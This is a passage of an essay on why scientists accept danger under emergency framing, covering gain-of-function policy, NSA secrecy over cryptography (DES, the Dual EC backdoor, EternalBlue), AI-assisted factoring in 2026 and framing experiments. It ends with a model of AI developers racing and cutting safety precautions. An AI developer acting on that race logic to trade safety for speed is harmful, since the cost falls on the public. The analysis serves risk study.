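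The two sides disagreed about the size of the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium, estimated it from American accident records in a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*. Laboratories working with listed germs had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a pandemic risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

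Fouchier answered in the same journal in 2015 that those records did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra containment and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a risk at least three million times smaller than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's reasoning about flawed arguments applies directly to a number this small. If there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's calculation missed something, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year, then the combined risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times his figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weakness, because it relies on only four infections, in workers who were handling other germs under varied conditions.

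The risk of an escape also grows with the number of laboratories. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester counted 42 institutions working with live germs that could start a pandemic, and assumed that each had a 0.3 per cent chance of an escape every year. On those figures, the chance of at least one escape in 13 years is 1 − 0.997^(42 × 13), or about 80 per cent. The chance of a pandemic is lower, because most escapes would infect few people or none.

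NIH later commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits in full. Its 2016 report mostly compared experiments with one another, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate absolute probabilities. The risk was therefore too uncertain for the break-even point to settle the dispute.

### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, after that summer's accidents, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Such research gives germs new or stronger properties. The appeal to preparedness then loosened the restrictions. An agency head could exempt work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and NIH let several projects resume within months. A framework adopted in 2017 replaced the pause with a special review,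 which examined only a handful of projects.

The Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin scientists and governments still dispute, made the risk from laboratories an emergency in itself. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his staff to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In his executive order, he described "dangerous gain-of-function" research as a threat to Americans and told agencies to stop funding it. Within two days NIH refused new applications for such research, and that summer it suspended existing projects. The White House missed the September deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and the replacement came more than ten months late.

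On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal money for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or recreating an extinct one. Under the policy, such work should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance." An independent board must review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Agency heads can ask for a 30-day review if a project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided the benefits exceed the risks.

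That fast track shortens the review but does not lift the ban. However, a footnote to the ban says funders should weigh a project's value for developing vaccines and drugs against the harm it might do. One agency could therefore treat a risky vaccine study as forbidden while another judges it worth the risk.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter rules, warned that this policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight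 of foreign collaboration* that banning research against disease was also risky, and that the money should go into safer facilities.

Since 2025, emergency framing has tightened the rules by presenting the research itself as the threat. Critics of the rules now make the preparedness argument, but the government also claims to be protecting national security.

The new system is still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage (until 17 November) and 180 days in another (until 16 January 2027). The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the review board are in place. NIH is drafting wider safety rules to cover all biological hazards, and took comments on them until 19 October. The ban applies only to federal money, and extending it to private work would require an act of Congress, so a company that takes no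 federal money can still legally fund the research.

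## What did national security ask cryptographers to keep quiet about?

The dispute over cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, has mostly been about whether to tell people that their protection is weak, whereas biologists argued about whether to do dangerous experiments at all. A broken cipher lets thieves, police forces or foreign governments read and forge messages. The harm is spread thinly over millions of bank accounts, medical records and private conversations, and it rarely approaches a catastrophe, so this history is evidence about concealment much more than about risk tolerance.

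The government had a better reason for secrecy about codebreaking than the AEC's fear of lawsuits, because codebreaking works only while the target doesn't know about it. The historian David Kahn gave wartime examples in Foreign Affairs (1979). Decoded messages warned the American Seventh Army of a German attack, which it repelled with few losses, and gave the British their first clues to Hitler's V-weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman created in 1952, inherited this work. It reads foreign communications and protects American ones, and the two jobs conflict whenever foreigners and Americans use the same ciphers.

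### The length of a key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, began looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles data with a secret key of 56 binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try all 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit would double the work.

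Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports, based on declassified documents, that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each 8-bit cut makes it 256 times easier to search every possible key.

Two critics at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the engineer who much later analysed the 1957 limits on accidental detonations, thought 56 bits were too few. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every key in about 20 hours and would find the right one in half that time on average. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, or about $5,500 per message if it ran constantly for five years and broke two messages a day. Few organisations besides governments could have afforded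 it.

Other experts disagreed about the cost and the time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) records estimates from the bureau's August 1976 workshop. Bureau officials said that their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million would take six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The committee's staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. Most scientists they consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

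That judgement was sound, but officials had set a margin of safety for only a decade, and banks would use DES for a quarter of a century. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and two partners built a machine for less than $250,000. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, it tested 90 billion keys a second, which would cover them all in about nine days. It found the right key in 56 hours. Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES anyway, because the world had invested so much in equipment. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, says that American financial firms still relied on it almost entirely.

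Critics also suspected a secret weakness in the cipher's central tables, because IBM would not explain how it had designed them. IBM said the NSA had asked it not to. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that his team had known about a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the tables to resist it. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the method, which academics did not describe in print until about 1990. The cipher's real weakness was its short key, and the key length was public.

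### A letter about arms exports

"New Directions in Cryptography", published by Diffie and Hellman in 1976, caused the NSA more trouble. It described public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Stanford Magazine quotes an internal history saying that the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had worked without secret material. British government cryptographers had already found their own version and named it "non-secret encryption", according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The British kept it secret until 1997, but secrecy had gained them only a few years' lead.

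In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that speakers might break arms export laws, because the government listed cipher devices as munitions. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee's staff concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

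Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Hellman agreed that secrecy about ciphers had helped to win the Second World War, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for them. He wrote that poor commercial ciphers posed "an internal national security threat". He had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they had refused to tell him. Schwartz thought publication was legal. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz also said that Stanford would defend him in court, but "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you."

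Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had papers to present. At first they wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they let Hellman speak for them. On 10 October 1977 they stood beside him on stage at Cornell University while he described their work. The government took no action against any of them.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised President Carter's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required permission to publish privately developed ideas about cryptography. The administration did not release this opinion, and researchers kept working under the threat of those rules until a House subcommittee printed it in 1980. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the opinion and that one hires lawyers for "opinions that will support the positions you have taken."

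### Wartime secrecy without a war

The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principle secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive device that scrambled voices on the radio. After protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

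The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) traces the power to order inventions kept secret to a 1917 wartime measure passed by Congress. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman declared a national emergency. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 kept existing secrecy orders in force, without review, until six months after that emergency ended. Nobody formally ended the emergency for decades, so the orders could stand until March 1979. There were 3,435 orders in the summer of 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958, and the number never fell below about 4,100 in the next twenty years. The committee concluded that the system "functions today without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

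In the committee's example, the Air Force declassified the radar-absorbing tiles on the F-111 aircraft in September 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap was so expensive. The secrecy order on the patent application still remained until February 1975. Officials kept applying rules adopted in an emergency long after the reason for them had gone, much as Hanford kept up its wartime pace after Japan's surrender.

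The NSA was among the more careful users of the power by 1980. It had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and kept seven, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake, since the material was already in print, and set up a panel of senior staff to review such requests. But he had personally approved the Seattle order after his reviewers disagreed. He told *Science* that in cases of doubt "we should err on the side of national security."

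### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned of a "very real and critical danger" from "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters", as quoted by MIT CSAIL. He said scholars might rediscover codebreaking methods that the NSA was already using, and foreign governments would then change their ciphers. Scholars might also publish the principles behind American cipher machines, some of which stayed in service for decades.

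Inman said any restriction should cover only a small core of information, and that the government should have to prove its case before a judge and compensate people who lost money. But he could not show the public his evidence. He told the House subcommittee that American publications had caused the NSA to lose intelligence, and that only the congressional intelligence committee had seen the documented cases.

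In securitization terms, Inman was asking academics to accept that their journals had become a security matter. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to consider his request, with Davida and the NSA's general counsel among its nine members. The counsel proposed that the group accept the danger without proof for the time being. In May 1980 the group voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, but left open whether such a system was desirable.

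The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors could send the NSA a paper when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would suggest any cuts or delays. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal.

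Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that in this field nobody could separate basic research from its applications. At the House hearing he had pointed out that cheap microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that officials would cite the group's report to justify it.

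His fears did not come true. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. According to Wallerstein, the scheme suited cryptography because the field had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one agency able to judge them. The arrangement lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The researchers had accepted a claim of danger without evidence, but they gave up very little.

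Some government advisers already thought that weak civilian systems were the greater danger. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, recommended minimising restraints on private work. Inman later came close to this view. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had feared, and that the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter showed the harm poor civilian security could do. Asked whether he would decide the same way again, he said he would have wanted to know how soon researchers could make good ciphers available.

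Hellman had been right about the need for strong ciphers, but he later admitted that during the quarrel he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right. He realised this while watching *The Day After Trinity*, the film in which Robert Wilson wondered why he had not left Los Alamos. Hellman thought the bomb physicists had decided what they wanted to do and then found a reason for it, and that he had done the same. He still would have published most of his work.

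### A secret advantage in random numbers

Anyone could see that DES keys were short and argue about it, but a later standard had a flaw that only its designer could use. Ciphers need keys that nobody can guess, and computers make them with a random-number generator. The generator uses a secret internal number to produce output, then updates that number. Anyone who learns the number can predict all later output, and therefore the keys made from it.

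In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual EC DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. If the internal number is *s*, the generator uses *s* × *Q* to make its output and *s* × *P* to make its next internal number. Suppose the designer had secretly chosen a number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. Then

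*s* × *P* = *d* × (*s* × *Q*).

The designer could multiply a piece of output by *d* to get the generator's next internal number. The output omits a few digits of *s* × *Q*, but a computer can quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities. Nobody else could work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, because that is as hard as breaking good elliptic-curve ciphers.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007, but accused no one, since the points might have been chosen innocently. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year, part of it spent on influencing commercial products and standards. The *Times* said that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST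 immediately advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

No outsider has seen *d*, so the case against the NSA rests on documents and on the lack of any other good reason to promote a slow generator. Michael Wertheimer, then the agency's research director, wrote in 2015 that its continued support for Dual EC after 2007 was regrettable, but he did not admit that the agency knew *d*.

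The advantage also proved easy to steal. In December 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewall software, which used Dual EC with Juniper's own *Q*. Researchers who examined the code found that in 2012 somebody had replaced that point with another, which would have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic through the back door already there.

### EternalBlue

Intelligence agencies also keep secret the flaws they find in other people's software. The NSA discovered one in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers and wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used the tool for more than five years and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

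A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded money and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Estimates of the total damage ran as high as $4 billion.

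On 27 June Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It combined EternalBlue with a second NSA exploit and a tool for stealing passwords, so it could also infect computers that had Microsoft's patch. It spread far outside Ukraine and cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, although EternalBlue was responsible for only part of that.

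### The case for keeping some flaws secret

In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, set out the official position that disclosing a flaw can mean losing intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, but that a large stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected. Agencies weigh each flaw under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. The NSA has said it disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Officials also use a race narrative, correctly saying that rivals will not give up their own stockpiles in return.

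The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017) studied about 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 publicly reported flaws and found that 15 to 20 per cent had a second discoverer within a year. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is 25 per cent at RAND's rate (1 − 0.943^5) and 56 per cent at a rate of 15 per cent. The RAND sample is closer to what a spy agency collects, so the lower figure may be the better estimate for the NSA.

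Neither figure covers theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked. An agency can also expose a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and that the group may have copied them from an NSA attack on its own computers.

Earlier disclosure would not have prevented all the harm, since many organisations had still not installed Microsoft's repair when WannaCry struck two months after its release. But the NSA disclosed the flaw only when it had reason to think it had lost control of the tool, which left users weeks instead of years to protect themselves. In the break-even formula's terms, officials could see *q* and *R*, the intelligence that a flaw brought in, while *C* fell on hospitals and shipping companies that had no part in the decision. The NSA also runs the secretariat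 of the process that weighs these factors. The published rules are still an improvement on the 1970s, when Hellman could not find out which subjects to avoid.

### How cryptographers answered

The Snowden documents angered many academics. In May 2014 members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main scholarly society, adopted a statement in Copenhagen that "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards" and calls for faster work on tools that protect privacy. It imposed no duties on members and did not ask them to refuse money from intelligence agencies, so it committed them to less than the pledge against Star Wars had.

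In a 2015 lecture and essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that cryptography "rearranges power" by determining who can read what, so nobody who works on it can claim to be neutral. He compared his colleagues unfavourably with the physicists who had campaigned against nuclear weapons. He thought much academic work had become an elegant game that did little to protect ordinary people from surveillance. He urged researchers to think hard before taking military funding and to choose problems for their social value.

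Rogaway also examined how police frame the dispute. In their account, privacy is a private good and security a public one, new technology has tilted the balance towards privacy, and criminals will win unless officials get access. He answered that surveillance is a means of control that governments have often used against dissenters, and that privacy is a public good too. He exposes the assumptions in the police account better than he weighs its claims. Intercepted messages did save lives in 1944, and a cryptographer who accepts his politics still has to decide what to do about a cipher that protects an enemy army.

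### Disclosure in 2026

Cryptographers now have to decide much faster what to publish. RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one. Since 1991 researchers have measured that difficulty on a public list of challenge numbers. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored one with 862 bits, beating a record that had stood since February 2020, as PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records. He used the company's AI coding agent. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's Claude model, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026).

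Factoring a challenge number exposes nobody's messages but still warns users that keys of that size can be broken, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Lu at first published the factors but almost nothing about his method. Scientific American called his remark about using paper and pencil dubious and perhaps a joke. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a cipher like DES, which makes it roughly 260,000 times harder to break than DES. Weis gave users a more practical warning, that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. His agents had adapted software that was already public, so keeping the method secret would have protected those keys only briefly.

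Software flaws are more dangerous to announce, because an attacker can use the details immediately. Researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish only after a repair is ready. In October 2026, researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind most websites, reported two critical flaws this way, and The Next Web (October 2026) covered the emergency repairs. According to TechTarget (December 2026), word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired.

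The same tools weaken the case for stockpiling flaws. If AI audits raised the yearly chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw from 5.7 per cent to 50 per cent, its chance of staying secret for five years would fall from 75 per cent to about 3 per cent. Nobody has published a measured rate for 2026. Five days after the PHP fixes came out, SC Media UK (October 2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

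## Was it the emergency that moved scientists, or something else?

In the 1970s the director of the NSA told cryptographers that their papers endangered the nation, but most of them kept publishing. Nuclear physicists who heard similar appeals mostly kept building weapons. The cryptographers had university posts and open journals, while the physicists worked at secured sites for a single employer. An emergency alone may therefore not be enough to change what scientists will accept. Tolerance should rise and fall at different times depending on which of the likely causes is responsible, so the historical cases can help to separate them.

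### Fear and deadlines

If scientists accepted danger because they feared losing, their tolerance should have risen when the enemy looked stronger and fallen when the enemy weakened. Bethe's return to the hydrogen bomb after North Korea's invasion and Truman's choice of a test site in Nevada that December both fit this pattern. But Hanford released most of its iodine after Japan had surrendered, few at Los Alamos reconsidered their work when Germany collapsed, and Walske set his strict one-in-a-billion limit during the Vietnam War. Fear of losing explains several of the rises in tolerance but not why tolerance so often stayed high afterwards.

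Deadlines can produce the same shortcuts without any change in what people fear. If deadlines are the cause, safeguards should disappear when the schedule tightens and return when it eases, as they did at Sandia after Sputnik. The deadline can come from something other than the enemy's progress, as it did at Trinity, where it came from Truman's meeting with Stalin. But time pressure doesn't explain Hanford's peak in October 1945, after the war had ended.

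### Secrecy and divided work

Secrecy removes critics, so closed groups can be expected to make mistakes that outsiders would have caught. The AEC's errors about milk and fish fit this, and Kent's correction of the Brookhaven report shows that an outside reader can catch such mistakes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation.

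But Walske and the officers who wrote the 1957 report all worked in secret, and they proposed stricter limits than the existing ones. Sandia also put its safety switches back after criticism from an equally secret Air Force group. So secrecy does less harm when a project has independent reviewers.

Weapons projects also divided the work, so each person was responsible for the risk from one part and nobody was responsible for the total. Each part can then meet its own safety standard while the total risk grows, as Walske found in the nuclear stockpile and GAO found among biodefence laboratories. But Louis Slotin controlled every step of the experiment that killed him, so divided responsibility can't explain his carelessness.

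### Who stayed, and why

A laboratory's staff can become more tolerant of danger without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 of its 100 scientists think a project is too dangerous. If 20 of them leave and are replaced by people who don't mind, the worried share falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If this happened, tolerance should stay high after the emergency ends, because the likely objectors have gone. Rotblat's departure, Oppenheimer's lost clearance and Woodruff's move to a windowless office all suggest this kind of selection. But some scientists did change their minds. Bethe, for example, refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and joined in 1950. Measuring how much selection mattered would require counting who left and who joined each laboratory.

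Many scientists who left the weapons laboratories after the war soon returned. General Groves joked that their feet had begun to itch after about six months of freedom, because the work was "just too exciting". But according to an account reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, only a minority were free to choose, and most would have had to change their profession if they had not returned.

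Groves was describing fascination with the problem, which should keep scientists at work whether or not they have a rival. Oppenheimer's remark about a "technically sweet" design supports him. Fascination better explains why bomb designers stayed than it explains the risks taken at Hanford, where the operators were repeating an industrial process. Historians have long argued over another explanation, that scientists needed the money and the career.

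### Did military money redirect physics?

Paul Forman, a historian of physics, tallied American physicists' funding and its sources in "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), and Kaiser (2020) went through the figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, defence-related agencies, including the AEC, provided 96 per cent of it. By 1954 their share had risen to 98 per cent, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

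Forman concluded that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". He wrote that they were "far more used by rather than using American society" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, 1995). According to La Vie des idées (2022), he thought military money had shifted them from trying to understand the laws of nature to pursuing technical feats and gadgets.

Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. In the abstract, he agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he thinks physics flourished and diversified under them. This included particle physics, which had no obvious military use. According to Wang, Kevles believed that most physicists welcomed the arrangement, especially after the Korean War began.

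Wang's own case, the two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford, offers some support for each side. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked the government for $78 million and offered little reason beyond the machine's value to their field. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's science advisers added a Cold War reason, arguing that it would keep America in the lead, and in 1959 he asked Congress for $100 million. The physicists got the machine they wanted for their research, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union made it easier to fund.

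Later research has not settled the matter. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of laser physicists, whose field was a favourite example for Forman's side, and finds that the same people worked on military devices and on fundamental questions. In oceanography, however, Naomi Oreskes found that the US Navy's money shaped what scientists studied, according to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of her book, *Science on a Mission*.

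Forman and Kevles argued about which problems physicists chose, and neither measured how much danger physicists would accept. The funding figures still matter, because a physicist who wanted to refuse defence money in 1954 had almost nowhere else to apply, which would discourage people from objecting. But dependence on defence money can't explain why safety limits moved, because the military share of funding was already above 95 per cent when the AEC was reducing Hanford's releases.

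Benjamin Wilson, a historian at Harvard, makes a sharper accusation in his 2025 book *Strange Stability*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public about the arms race were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects. He shows that they had a financial motive, but establishing whether it changed their judgement would require a comparison with similar scientists who didn't have that income. The university scientists who signed the Star Wars pledge come closest, but they had other reasons to refuse.

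### What experiments have found

Historians can't rerun 1945 without the German threat, but psychologists can test the effect of framing by changing only the wording of a choice. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certainty. Another 155 students saw the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. In 2014 a group of laboratories repeated the test on more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half as large, at 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.13 in the original.

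Emergency framing presents holding back as a certain loss, so on this evidence it should make gambling more attractive. But it can also have the opposite effect, depending on the emotion it arouses. After the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted 973 Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism. Those who felt fear judged risks to be higher and planned more precautions than those who felt anger.

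Expertise does little to protect people from the effects of wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried some risk of immediate death but offered a better chance of long-term survival. When the researchers gave the results as survival rates, 84 per cent of the doctors chose surgery. Giving the same results as death rates made more of them avoid the immediate danger, and only half chose surgery.

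The closest test of race wording for AI is an experiment in Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a randomly chosen short news article. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and two warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war.

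GovAI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages did little to change opinions, with one exception. A warning that quoted Elon Musk produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The other warning, which quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of all humanity, described the same danger but had no such effect. The nationalist article did not raise support for investment either. Its readers may already have absorbed the message, because the control group had also read that a race was under way. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when they hear nothing about a race.

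Framing about other subjects can change support for regulating AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested 2,142 Americans and found that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation.

Polls suggest that the public can want to win the AI race and still want limits. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six out of ten or higher. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But polls can't show how much talk of a race changes people's minds, because they do not vary the wording at random.

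Nobody seems to have tested whether describing work as a race changes the risks that scientists accept in it. The closest evidence comes from the doctors, but they were choosing a treatment for a patient, not deciding whether to put the public in danger.

### A race in which nobody is careless

Economists and philosophers have asked whether a race would raise the risk even if everyone understood the danger and chose sensibly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

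A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore corresponds to *R*/*C* in the break-even formula.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But it also causes a disaster slightly more often in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

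*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected value is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. But if only one team switched to complete safety, its expected value would fall to 0.125, because it would usually lose the race.

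The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* = 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
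| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals raise the risk, except when capability counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

The risk also rises when teams know more about capabilities, which surprised the three researchers. When every capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The lead averages a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader is usually under pressure to cut safety. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether a rival is close behind, so it plans for the average case.

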